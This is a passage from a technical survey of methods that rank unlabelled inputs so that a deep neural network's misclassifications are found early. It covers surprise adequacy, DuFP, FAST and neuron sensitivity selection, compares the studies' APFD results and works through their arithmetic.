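| PC-LSA | 87.5 / 65.1 | 61.0 / 64.3 | 49.8 / 47.3 | 55.8 / 56.1 |
| PC-MDSA | 89.9 / 68.6 | 64.3 / 64.3 | 56.1 / 53.0 | 65.8 / 64.1 |
| PC-MLSA | 89.6 / 69.2 | 64.1 / 63.1 | 52.7 / 50.7 | 56.0 / 57.6 |
| PC-MMDSA | 79.9 / 66.3 | 56.2 / 63.9 | 51.4 / 48.9 | 60.4 / 60.8 |
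| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |

DSA is the best surprise score in all eight pools, but DeepGini beats it in each. Of the scores that allow for several clusters, the mixture usually improves on plain LSA, but MMDSA is worse than MDSA in every pool, perhaps because splitting a class into clusters leaves less data for each covariance matrix.

Surprise probably does worse than DeepGini because unusual inputs are not always hard to classify. A seven in odd handwriting may be far from every training image but look nothing like any other digit. The network may also misclassify an input that is near plenty of training data if it lies between two classes that are close together. DSA does best of the three surprise measures, perhaps because it takes some account of the gap between classes, which LSA and MDSA ignore.

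### Neighbours in the penultimate layer

Three later methods combine an input's distance to other inputs with uncertainty about its class. They find its neighbours in the penultimate layer, where inputs that the network treats similarly should be close together.

The simplest method is NNS, from *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (Bao, Sha and colleagues, 2023). It adds the network's uncertainty about an input's neighbours to its uncertainty about the input itself. Suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, so its DeepGini score is 0.04, and its neighbours' scores average 0.50. Weighting the two equally would give 0.27, which moves the image well up the list. Bao and colleagues argue that this also makes the selected inputs more diverse. NNS probably takes its neighbours from the pool rather than the training data. On DBPedia,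 which has 560,000 training texts, Li and colleagues ran it in 11 seconds, while methods that had to process those texts took about 20 minutes.

DATIS (2024), short for distance-aware test input selection, computes an uncertainty score from the distances between an input and its nearest training examples. If the network classifies an image as a cat but the nearest training images are dogs, the prediction has little support. DATIS then removes redundant inputs so that near-duplicates do not use up the budget. This second step produces an unranked set, so Li and colleagues omitted it when comparing rankings and called the remaining method DATIS_r.

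Li and colleagues' own method, DuFP, gives separate scores for two reasons to distrust a prediction. An input is ambiguous if another class fits it nearly as well as the predicted one, and atypical if even the predicted class fits it badly. Each score misses some faults that the other detects. In the toy problem with two crescents, for example, atypicality alone missed faults near the boundary.

DuFP works in four steps:

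1. **Store the training data.** Record the penultimate activations of every training input, scale each trace to length 1, and group the traces by their correct labels.
2. **Estimate a density for each class.** Let r(c) be the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training input in class c. With d neurons, the density is proportional to 1/r(c)ᵈ. The number k grows with the size of the class. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, the recommended setting gives a k of about 7.
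3. **Compute two scores.** Ambiguity is the probability of the strongest competing class divided by the probability of the predicted class. These probabilities come from the densities and the class sizes, not from softmax. Atypicality is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class.
4. **Combine them.** Take the logarithm of each score and rescale it so that the lowest value in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Then

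DuFP = (1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · atypicality

The default λ is 0.2, so ambiguity has four times the weight.

If all classes are the same size, ambiguity equals the ratio r(predicted)/r(competitor) raised to the power d. The logarithm turns that power into a factor of d, and the rescaling removes the factor. The same happens with atypicality, so DuFP depends only on the ratio of the two distances and the distance to the predicted class.

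That ratio is much like DSA, except that DuFP measures both distances from the new input. The ratio gives the following results for P, Q and R, with k = 1 and without scaling the traces to length 1.

| Input | Distance to nearest cat | Distance to nearest dog | Ambiguity, rescaled | Atypicality, rescaled | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
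| R | 5 | 2.24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DuFP separates P from Q, which DSA could not do. Atypicality matters for inputs that are far from all the training data. An input at distance 20 from the cats and 40 from the dogs is as ambiguous as one at distances 2 and 4, but it is much less typical of a cat.

One drawback is that each input's score depends on the rest of the pool. A single extreme input can stretch the scale of one component, which reduces that component's influence on the order of the other inputs.

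Li and colleagues compared these methods on their clean, corrupted and adversarial pools. The table gives the APFD for each, in that order.

| Dataset | DeepGini | NNS | DATIS_r | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 / 54.8 / 51.6 | 80.6 / 53.9 / 58.3 | 81.5 / 53.8 / 58.8 | 87.5 / 55.9 / 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 / 70.1 / 49.6 | 75.8 / 70.2 / 54.4 | 75.7 / 70.0 / 54.9 | 78.8 / 72.5 / 55.6 |
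| SVHN | 88.7 / 87.8 / 50.3 | 88.5 / 87.6 / 53.4 | 81.8 / 80.1 / 47.7 | 90.9 / 90.0 / 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9 / 86.0 / 84.3 | 87.0 / 86.2 / 84.6 | 85.9 / 85.2 / 83.5 | 87.4 / 86.6 / 85.1 |
| AG News | 85.1 / 73.2 / 75.8 | 84.6 / 72.5 / 75.7 | 81.2 / 66.6 / 74.0 | 86.3 / 74.8 / 76.5 |
| DBPedia | 90.7 / 80.7 / 82.7 | 90.0 / 80.3 / 82.4 | 95.7 / 77.7 / 83.2 | 95.6 / 81.8 / 84.7 |

DuFP beats DeepGini in all 18 pools, by 0.5 to 4.9 points on the clean pools and by more than 15 points on two of the adversarial ones. NNS and DATIS_r rarely beat DeepGini on clean data, although DATIS_r beats it by 5 points on DBPedia. These figures exclude the second step of DATIS, which would not improve its APFD score because APFD weights every fault equally.

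The advantage of NNS on attacked images may not be general. It scored higher than DeepGini on all four adversarial image pools in Li and colleagues' study, but lower on all six that Liu and colleagues tested. Half the images in each of Li and colleagues' pools were ordinary, whereas Liu and colleagues used only attacked images. This difference could affect the result if NNS finds its neighbours in the pool.

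Li and colleagues also tried other density estimates in DuFP, including a kernel density as in LSA, a single Gaussian as in MDSA, and a mixture as in MLSA. The nearest-neighbour estimate gave the highest APFD in every setting. The best λ was usually between the extremes, so both components contribute. For ImageNet-100, however, tuning λ on held-out training data gave 0.01, which makes DuFP almost purely a measure of ambiguity. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many classes and the few training images in each.

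### Why two studies disagree about DSA

Liu and colleagues found that DSA and DeepGini performed about equally on CIFAR-10, with RAUCs of 0.943 and 0.942. But on the clean CIFAR-10 pool, Li and colleagues measured an APFD of 50.3 for DSA, about what random order would give, and 77.2 for DeepGini.

The difference in measures does not explain this. For a large pool, APFD is roughly RAUC multiplied by 1 − p/2, where p is the share of images the network misclassifies. Liu and colleagues' network misclassified 4.5% of the images, so an RAUC of 0.943 corresponds to an APFD of about 92.2. Li and colleagues call their version "per-class DSA", but that does not explain it either, because ordinary DSA already uses the predicted class.

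A more important difference is that Li and colleagues ranked the inputs by surprise coverage instead of sorting them by DSA. They converted the DSA values into coverage following Weiss and Tonella, who divide the range of surprise into 1,000 equal buckets. Li and colleagues then used CAM to rank the inputs greedily by how many new buckets each one covers.

Kim and colleagues designed surprise coverage to show how widely a test set ranges from familiar inputs to very strange ones. They did not want only the strangest inputs, since a picture of a traffic sign is of little use for testing an animal classifier. However, surprise coverage discards most of what DSA measures, which is a drawback for finding faults early. Every input covers exactly one bucket, so CAM does not favor the most surprising input over the least surprising one. After at most 1,000 choices, none of the remaining 9,000 or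 more inputs adds coverage, so they are all tied.

The network that Li and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 misclassified about 1,970 of the 10,000 images. Suppose that CAM filled all 1,000 buckets and that the first 1,000 inputs were all faults. The other 970 faults would be scattered among the 9,000 tied inputs, at an average position of about 5,500. The average position of all the faults would then be about 2,960, for an APFD of 70.4. So even a perfect surprise score, ranked this way with ties in random order, would be expected to give a lower APFD than DeepGini's 77.2.

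DSA actually scored between 49.3 and 50.5, much lower than 70.4, in all 15 pools where Li and colleagues ran it. Probably only a few buckets contained any inputs. Weiss and Tonella set the top of the range from the surprise values in the pool, and DSA can become very large when dist_b is small. If one input has a DSA of 100, each bucket is 0.1 wide, and all the inputs with a DSA below 2 fall into 20 buckets.

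When Weiss and Tonella tried both rankings on MNIST, sorting by DSA gave an APFD of 92.5 and the bucketed version gave roughly 65, about the same as Feng and colleagues had found earlier. The loss may be smaller on other datasets, because Weiss and Tonella describe the bucketed version as only mildly worse in general.

Liu and colleagues state that their DSA came from a third-party library, but not how they ordered the inputs. Judging by their results, they almost certainly sorted by the raw values. On MNIST with LeNet-5, they report an RAUC of 0.982 for DSA, which corresponds to an APFD of about 98, far above the 65 that bucketing gave in the two other studies. On CIFAR-10, a bucketed ranking could reach the reported 0.943 only if about 420 of the 446 faults were among the first 1,000 inputs, which is very unlikely because each of those faults would need its own bucket.

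The distances clearly contain useful information about faults, and DuFP provides further evidence of this on the same network where DSA appeared to fail. DuFP relies mainly on a ratio of distances much like DSA's, sorts by the result directly, and reaches 78.8 on that CIFAR-10 pool.

The ranking step therefore explains why DSA fell to the level of random order, but sorting by DSA would not necessarily have matched DeepGini. In Weiss and Tonella's experiments, sorted DSA was still almost 10 points behind DeepGini on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues may also have weakened DSA by computing it from all the intermediate activations, since Kim and colleagues gained a lot by using one deep layer.

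Differences in training may account for the rest. Liu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 300 passes through the data, and the one in question reached 95.5% accuracy, while Weiss and Tonella's networks averaged 69.2%. Late in training, each class's activations tend to gather tightly around their mean, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean. This is called neural collapse. Distances and class probabilities then carry much the same information, so DSA and DeepGini should produce similar rankings. This would fit Liu and colleagues' other results, where the two scores differed by at most 0.03 across 14 dataset-network pairs.

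The same caution applies to the other surprise scores in Li and colleagues' comparison, because all of them went through the bucketing step. For example, PC-MDSA's score of 51.5 on the clean CIFAR-10 pool is little evidence of how well it would do if a team labelled the most surprising inputs first.

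## Finding the neurons that matter

Coverage criteria and surprise scores mostly treat all the neurons they measure the same way, although many of those neurons have little to do with the network's decision. Some methods use only one deep layer, and others select individual neurons.

A neuron's activation is a poor guide to its influence. A very active neuron has almost no effect on the next layer if its outgoing weights are near zero. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, add that an active neuron may be raising the score of a wrong class, and neuron coverage still counts it.

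The other reason is the amount of computation required. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) counts 52 neurons in LeNet-1 and 94,059 in ResNet-50. Even small networks can have too many combinations of neuron states to check. If each of the 84 neurons in LeNet-5's penultimate layer had only two states, there would be 2⁸⁴ combinations, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵.

### Passing relevance back from the output

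Gerasimou and colleagues pick neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining individual predictions. It starts with the score of the predicted class before softmax and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer, then divides each share again, layer by layer. If a neuron j has activation aⱼ and its connection to neuron k has weight wⱼₖ, then

relevance of j = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + ε)] · relevance of k

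The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose three penultimate neurons feed the "cat" output, and ignore ε.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight to "cat" | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |

The relevances add up to the cat score, 3. C is the most active neuron, but it counts against the decision. B contributes the most, even though its activation is the lowest.

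DeepImportance, the method of Gerasimou and colleagues, takes a trained network and its training data and works in four steps:

1. Compute the relevance of every neuron for every training input, and add up each neuron's values.
2. Keep the m neurons with the highest totals in one layer, usually the penultimate one. The experiments use an m between 4 and 12.
3. Group each of these neurons' training activations into clusters. An automatic criterion sets the number of clusters, which was between two and four.
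4. Assign each test input to the nearest combination of clusters. Importance-driven coverage (IDC) is the share of all combinations that at least one test input reaches.

Six neurons with two clusters each give 64 combinations.

The result is one percentage for a whole test set, which would be hard to turn into a ranking. CTM would leave all inputs tied, as with top-1 coverage. With six neurons there were at most 486 combinations, and the 10,000 MNIST test images reached 47% of them in LeNet-5, so CAM would run out of new combinations after at most 228 images.

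To check that the chosen neurons matter, Gerasimou and colleagues altered the most relevant pixels of each image and measured how far the activations moved. In LeNet-5, the activations of the important neurons moved by 4.18 on average, compared with 0.93 for the same number of random neurons. In a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, the distances were 112.0 and 47.2. Part of the gap may arise because relevance grows with activation, so the method favours neurons with large activations, which can also move further.

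The evidence that IDC responds to faults is weaker. Adding images with random noise to the MNIST test set raised the IDC of LeNet-5 from 47.0% to 48.1%, and adding images from a simple one-step attack raised it to 51.6%. The same attack raised SNAC much more, from 13.8% to 71.3%. However, the subtler Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack did not change SNAC, while it raised IDC to 49.8%.

DeepImportance uses the same neurons for every input. *NPC* (neuron path coverage; Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead finds the most relevant neurons in each layer separately for each input. These neurons form the input's critical decision path. Xie and colleagues cluster the paths of the training inputs within each predicted class and merge each cluster into one typical path. They then measure how widely a test set's paths differ from the typical ones. One version compares which neurons are on the path, and another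 compares their activations.

When they masked the outputs of the neurons on an input's path, the prediction changed in 98.9% of cases on average. The network's decisions clearly depend on those neurons, but correct decisions depend on them as much as wrong ones do. Their finding that path coverage can distinguish test sets of the same size with different numbers of natural errors is more relevant to testing. Chen, Yan and colleagues had found that ordinary coverage mostly fails to do this.

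Both methods measure test sets, but relevance can also be used to score single inputs. Guo, Tao and Huang (2024), in *Neuron importance-aware coverage analysis for deep neural network testing*, find important neurons from their cumulative contribution on the training data, then measure how differently those neurons behave on a new input. This is close to surprise adequacy restricted to important neurons. They report up to 14.7% better accuracy in capturing error-revealing inputs than existing adequacy metrics, but this comparison does not show whether the score would beat DeepGini.

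### Removing neurons that correct decisions do not need

In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) measure a neuron's contribution more directly, by switching it off. They focus more on the least important neurons than on the most important. In two networks, they found that the neurons that contribute least to confident correct predictions can still contribute substantially to confident errors.

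FAST takes a trained network, a sample of its training data and the unlabelled pool. It treats each feature map as one neuron and works within a single deep layer.

1. For each class, collect training inputs that the network classifies correctly with a probability above 0.9.
2. Set one neuron to zero and record how much the average probability of the correct class falls. This is the neuron's contribution to that class. Repeat for every neuron in the layer.
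3. For each class, mark the neurons with the lowest contributions, for example the bottom 5%.
4. Run each pool input and note its predicted class. Set the neurons marked for that class to zero, recompute the remaining layers, and calculate DeepGini from the new probabilities.

Suppose a network with two classes labels two photographs "cat", each with a gap of 3 between the class scores and a DeepGini score of 0.09. One photograph actually shows a dog, and a marked neuron supplies 2.5 of its gap, while the same neuron supplies only 0.1 of the gap for the other, which does show a cat. Removing the neuron reduces the dog photograph's gap to 0.5 and raises its DeepGini score to 0.47, which puts this confident error near the top of the list. The cat photograph's score rises only to 0.10.

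Chen, Sun and colleagues tested eight combinations of dataset and network on clean images and on images damaged by blur, noise and similar effects. The table gives the average APFD in percent.

| Method | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| FAST | 85.4 | 73.6 |
| NNS | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepGini | 83.0 | 71.2 |
| DSA | 81.8 | 71.0 |
| NBC | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| NAC | 42.1 | 46.7 |

FAST ranked first in all eight clean pools and in seven of the eight damaged ones. Its largest gain over DeepGini on clean images was 4.3 points, for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The gains were smaller on film reviews (0.8 points) and spoken commands (0.9 points). DSA stayed within about a point of DeepGini on average, which supports the view that the bucketed ranking caused DSA's collapse in the study by Li and colleagues.

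The choice of neurons matters. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons in 50 separate runs and averages the probabilities, scored 82.3 on clean images, slightly below plain DeepGini. Removing too many neurons worsens results because correct predictions also lose confidence. Chen, Sun and colleagues recommend removing 3% to 10%. The method sometimes did worse in shallow layers than removing no neurons.

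### Sharing out a change in prediction

Jin and colleagues developed DeepSensor to find the neurons responsible when a small disturbance changes a network's prediction. The method adds slight noise to an image and measures the change in loss, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls. It then divides this change among the neurons using Shapley values, a way from game theory to divide a joint result among the players who produced it.

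Let v(s) be the change in loss when only the neurons in the set s are switched on. The marginal contribution of a neuron n to a set is v(s) minus the value of the same set without n. With N neurons in all and |s| in the set,

Shapley value of n = Σ [(|s| − 1)! (N − |s|)! / N!] · [v(s) − v(s without n)]

where the sum runs over all sets that include n. For two neurons, suppose that noise changes the loss by 0 when both are off, by 0.4 with only neuron 1 on, by 0.1 with only neuron 2 on, and by 0.9 with both on. Each neuron can join first or second, and the two orders count equally:

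- Neuron 1 adds 0.4 when it joins first and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.6.
- Neuron 2 adds 0.1 when it joins first and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.3.

The values add up to the full change of 0.9. Jin and colleagues call a neuron excitable if its value exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, so only neuron 1 qualifies.

The paper leaves out some details needed to reproduce the method. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute even for LeNet-1, where each of the 52 neurons belongs to 2⁵¹ sets, or about two quadrillion, so Jin and colleagues must have used an approximation. They probably also rescaled the values. In one VGG16 example, 37% of the 12,426 neurons became excitable. If each of these had a raw value above 0.5, the total change in loss would exceed 2,000 unless negative values offset it, and the loss on an image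 is normally far smaller.

DeepSensor generates new inputs from a correctly classified seed image. It keeps 100 altered versions of the image and repeatedly moves them towards the versions that excite the most neurons. It would need changes to rank an unlabelled pool, because calculating the loss requires the correct label. A tester might substitute the predicted class, but Jin and colleagues did not test this. They also leave naturally misclassified inputs to future work.

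The main experiment compared DeepSensor with three coverage-guided generators over 20 rounds on 1,000 seeds. With LeNet-5, DeepSensor produced 18,349 errors and the best rival, DeepHunter, produced 18,323. With a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the numbers were 18,025 and 17,384. If each seed yields one image per round, the maximum is 20,000, so there was little room to improve. The variety of errors differed more, as each LeNet-5 seed led to an average of 2.9 different wrong classes with DeepSensor and 2.5 with DeepHunter.

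DeepSensor's advantage was largest on networks with a planted defect. Jin and colleagues stamped patches on some of the training images and gave them all the same label. With 10% of the MNIST training images altered, 757 of 1,000 DeepSensor images caused errors in LeNet-5, compared with 204 for the best competing method.

### Learning from past errors

A team with labelled examples can also look for neurons that tend to be active when the network is wrong. *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) borrows this approach from program debugging, where a line of code is suspicious if failing tests run it more often than passing tests do.

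They run the training inputs and count, for each neuron, how often it is active and inactive on correct and on wrong predictions. The threshold for "active" depends on the distribution of the neuron's outputs. A debugging formula then turns the four counts into a suspiciousness score. One well-known formula, Tarantula, uses the share W of wrong predictions on which the neuron is active and the share C of correct ones:

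suspiciousness = W / (W + C)

A neuron active on 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the correct ones scores 0.86. A neuron active on 60% of both scores 0.50, however strongly it influences the output. The scores can be unreliable for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, because they are based on few errors. A network with 99.9% accuracy on 60,000 images makes only 60.

Guo and colleagues use suspicious neurons in two tools. MOON (2023) searches an unlabelled set of existing inputs for a diverse subset that activates suspicious neurons. SUNTest (2025) uses MOON to choose seed inputs, then generates new inputs by altering the seeds to increase the outputs of suspicious neurons. Across eight networks, SUNTest found up to 310.5 more faults than other generators, and between 29.2 and 80.9 more types of fault. These results are only indirect evidence for MOON, which cannot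 alter the inputs it selects.

Chen, Ge and Zheng (2022), in *ActGraph*, also learn from labelled errors, but they use a second model to determine which neurons matter. For each input, they represent the last four layers as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. They rescale each layer's weights and activations to between 0 and 1. An edge's weight is the connection's weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron it leads into, and a node's value is the sum of its incoming edge weights.

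That sum adds little by itself, since it equals the neuron's activation times a constant. The next step combines each node's incoming edges with the sums of the nodes they come from. The result is more informative because it depends on which connected neurons are active together. ActGraph feeds these values from the last two layers to a ranking model made of decision trees, which learns from 2,000 labelled inputs, half of them misclassified. It then ranks existing inputs by the model's score.

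The table gives the RAUC for the first 100 inputs, averaged over four image networks. PRIMA is a learned ranking method that alters inputs and networks and checks whether the predictions change. "Plain activations" means a ranking model trained on the last hidden layer and the output, without a graph.

| Pool | ActGraph | Plain activations | PRIMA | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
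| Rotated, shifted or flipped | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| JSMA attack (few pixels changed) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| C&W attack | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

On unaltered images, ActGraph does only as well as DeepGini, despite using 2,000 labels. In the other pools, the faults were the only altered images, so a ranking model trained on the same kind of alteration could score well just by recognising the alteration.

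A second experiment in *ActGraph* partly counters this objection. The ranking model learned only from errors on unaltered images, then ranked a mixture of all four kinds. Its RAUC for the first 100 inputs averaged 0.92, compared with 0.79 for DeepGini, so it must have learned something that ordinary errors and altered images have in common.

### Three meanings of "important"

These methods use three different ideas of importance, and they also produce different things.

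| Method | What makes a neuron important | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepImportance, NPC | Contribution to the decision | Coverage of a test set |
| FAST | Contribution to correct decisions | Ranking of existing inputs |
| DeepSensor | Contribution to a change in prediction | New inputs |
| MOON | Association with errors | Subset of existing inputs |
| SUNTest | Association with errors | New inputs |
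| ActGraph | Association with errors, learned by a second model | Ranking of existing inputs |

A neuron can rank first on one of these measures and low on the others. Suppose a network has three neurons in its penultimate layer, which respond to whiskers, grainy texture and sofas respectively. The next table shows their activations on a typical cat photograph, before and after adding faint noise. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses the change in the cat score instead of the loss. The last two columns cover all images that the network labels "cat".

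| Neuron | Activation, before → after | Weight to "cat" | Relevance | Change in cat score | Active on wrong / correct | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 4 → 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 90% / 90% | 0.50 |
| Grain | 0.1 → 1.6 | −2 | −0.2 | −3 | 5% / 5% | 0.50 |
| Sofa | 0.3 → 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 60% / 10% | 0.86 |

The whiskers neuron supplies nearly all of the cat score, so it ranks first by relevance. But noise does not change its activation, and it is active equally often in right and wrong predictions. The grain neuron barely affects the original decision, yet it accounts for the whole change under noise, and selecting neurons by sensitivity would also pick it. The sofa neuron stands out only in the record of errors, perhaps because many dogs in the pool are lying on sofas. FAST might remove it for the class "cat", since the network hardly needs it to recognize real cats.

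The choice of measure also affects how many faults a method finds. Chen, Sun and colleagues kept the rest of FAST the same but chose the neurons to remove by average activation, activation frequency, variance or gradient, or at random. Their own measure gave clearly higher APFD scores overall. The gradient did about as well on MNIST but worst on Fashion-MNIST, and some of the other measures did worse than random removal.

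## Scoring an input by how far a small change moves its sensitive neurons

NSS alters each input slightly and ranks the inputs by how much the activations of the network's most sensitive neurons change, with the largest changes first. It needs no labels and, unlike surprise adequacy, no training data.

### Neuron sensitivity in research on attacks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, introduced the measure to study adversarial images. They run a network on an image x and on an attacked version x′ and compare the outputs of each neuron. They treat a whole feature map as one neuron, so they average the change over its d positions and then over N pairs of images:

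sensitivity = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/d) · Σ |activation for xᵢ − activation for xᵢ′|

where the inner sum runs over the positions. If a map with four positions goes from (1, 0, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 1), the changes are 0, 1, 2 and 0, which average 0.75. The neurons with the highest sensitivity in a layer are its sensitive neurons.

Sensitive neurons matter for resisting attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 partly on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and it correctly classified 37.4% of strongly attacked test images. Adding a training penalty for movement in the most sensitive 10% of neurons raised this to 39.6%. Applying the penalty to a random 10% of neurons instead lowered accuracy to 35.5%, and applying it to all neurons gave 37.9%.

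A sensitive neuron does not necessarily have much influence on the network's decision. In one late layer of a VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons once by sensitivity and once by how much they contributed to the wrong class. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.43 over the ten classes.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to rotated or blurred images. An attack searches for a change that pushes the image across the decision boundary, so the neurons that move most are likely to be involved in the error. Rotating an image involves no such search. Even random noise had a different effect from an attack in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The relative movement grew from layer to layer under attack, but with noise it peaked in the third layer and dropped sharply before growing again.

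### From the output to the hidden layers

Other researchers had already used mild transformations to detect errors, but they compared only the network's outputs. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) argues that a prediction is more likely to be right if it stays the same when the image is blurred, mirrored or turned grey. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the network gives class probabilities p for the original and q for the altered image,

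divergence = Σ p · log(p/q)

A change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.88, 0.12) gives a divergence of 0.002, and a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) gives 0.23. Any image whose divergence exceeds a threshold counts as a probable error.

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection*, wanted a score based on hidden neurons because output-based scores can miss confident errors. They first tried the simplest option, applying DeepGini's formula to the hidden activations of the last encoder layer, just before the part of the network that computes the class scores.

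This "internal Gini" did worse than random selection. On MNIST, with a budget of 5% of the pool, its FDR was 18.6% for LeNet-1, compared with 21.3% for random selection, and 15.0% for LeNet-5, compared with 18.8%. It also had a lower FDR than random selection at budgets of 10%, 15% and 20%. Some of these gaps could be due to chance. If the pool held 10,000 images, a 5% budget would be 500 images, and the FDR of a random sample that size typically varies by nearly two percentage points.

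The formula's failure here is not surprising, because one minus the sum of squares measures doubt only if the values are probabilities of competing classes. Activations of 2 and 1 give 1 − (4 + 1) = −4, so without rescaling the formula ranks inputs with weak activations first. If the activations are rescaled to add up to 1, it gives the highest scores to inputs that activate many neurons equally. But equal activation need not indicate doubt, since a photograph that equally activates a neuron for whiskers and one for pointed ears is probably a clear picture of a cat.

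NSS avoids this problem because it never has to interpret an activation. It only measures how much the activation changes.

### How NSS ranks a pool

For a neuron N, an input x and its altered version x′, the sensitivity is

S = |N(x) − N(x′)|

Huang and colleagues describe this as normalised by the size of the neuron's output, as in the definition by Zhang and colleagues, but their own formula does not divide by that size. The two definitions agree if every neuron outputs a single number. Huang and colleagues seem to count neurons this way, since their 2023 preprint gives the last encoder layer of ResNet-20 as 4,096 neurons, which matches 64 feature maps of 8 by 8 positions with each position counted separately.

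The method first finds the sensitive neurons and then scores the inputs.

1. **Sample the pool.** Draw a random 10% of the unlabelled inputs.
2. **Alter each sampled input.** Choose one of seven mild transformations at random: shift, rotation, scaling, shear, contrast, brightness or blur. The strength is random too. A rotation, for example, is between 5 and 25 degrees.
3. **Add up the movement.** Run the network on the original and on the altered version, and add each neuron's change to a running total for that neuron.
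4. **Keep the sensitive neurons.** These are the 10% of neurons with the highest totals.
5. **Score the whole pool.** Alter every input with a new random transformation, run both versions, and add up the changes in the sensitive neurons only.
6. **Rank.** Sort the inputs by score, highest first, and label as many as the budget allows.

Step 4 of the published algorithm selects neurons by their total movement across inputs, but Huang and colleagues also describe it as keeping the neurons that are sensitive "in most sample pairs". These two rules can select different neurons. Suppose one neuron moves by 0.1 on each of three inputs, and another moves by 0.9 on one of them and not at all on the other two. The second neuron has the higher total, 0.9 against 0.3, but the first moves on more inputs. The published algorithm can therefore select a neuron that reacts strongly to only a few inputs.

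A 10% sample seems to be enough to find these neurons. Over five runs, the lists of sensitive neurons had a Cohen's kappa above 0.95, where 1 means complete agreement. The algorithm in the 2023 preprint used the whole pool for this step.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the scoring with six inputs and three sensitive neurons. The table gives the changes in each neuron.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
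|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| x₄ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| x₅ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| x₆ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |

For x₁, the activations fall from 0.4 to 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.4, so the score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. The changes for x₅ add up to 0.25, not the 0.2 in the published table, so x₅ ties with x₄ instead of ranking below it. The order from highest score to lowest is x₁, x₃, x₄ and x₅ (tied), x₆, x₂.

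In this example, the choice of neurons affects the order of the inputs. Over the six inputs, neuron 1 moves by 0.45 in total, neuron 2 by 0.5 and neuron 3 by 0.35. If the method kept only the most sensitive neuron, it would keep neuron 2, and x₃ would overtake x₁.

Huang and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the network has not learned enough about inputs of that kind. An input like x₂, which moves no neurons, would then not be worth labeling.

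### Whether the score tracks accuracy

To test this, Huang and colleagues scored the pools for eight combinations of dataset and network, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They divided each pool into ten groups by score and computed the network's accuracy on each group. Accuracy fell as the score rose. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was between −0.92 and −0.99, and the rank correlation was between −0.93 and −1.00.

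These correlations are so strong partly because each is computed from only ten averages. Averaging removes nearly all the variation between individual inputs, and a rank correlation of −1 means only that accuracy fell at every step, however slightly.

Suppose the ten groups are equally large and accuracy falls by two points at each step, from 85% in the lowest-scoring group to 67% in the highest. The correlation between group number and group accuracy is then −1, but the correlation between an input's group number and whether the network classifies it correctly is only −0.13. A team that labelled the highest-scoring group would find that the network misclassified 33% of the inputs, compared with 24% in a random sample.

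NSS did much better than this in the actual experiments. For LeNet-1 on MNIST, faults made up 70.6% of the top tenth of the pool. The correlations alone could not have shown this, because a much weaker score would have correlations about as strong.

The makeup of the pools may also have contributed to the correlation. They consisted of test images that Huang and colleagues had altered with one of the seven transformations, and some transformations cause more errors than others. If blurred images, for example, were both harder to classify and more likely to get high scores, this would contribute to the correlation even if the score could not distinguish one blurred image from another.

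In the 2023 preprint, Huang and colleagues trained two versions of the network for each of the eight combinations, and the less accurate version always had the higher neuron sensitivity. This fits their interpretation of the score, but it compares networks, so it does not help a team choose which inputs to label for a given network.

### How many neurons to keep

Huang and colleagues also varied the share of neurons that NSS keeps from the last encoder layer. The table gives the FDR in percent when they selected 20% of the pool. The average covers all eight combinations.

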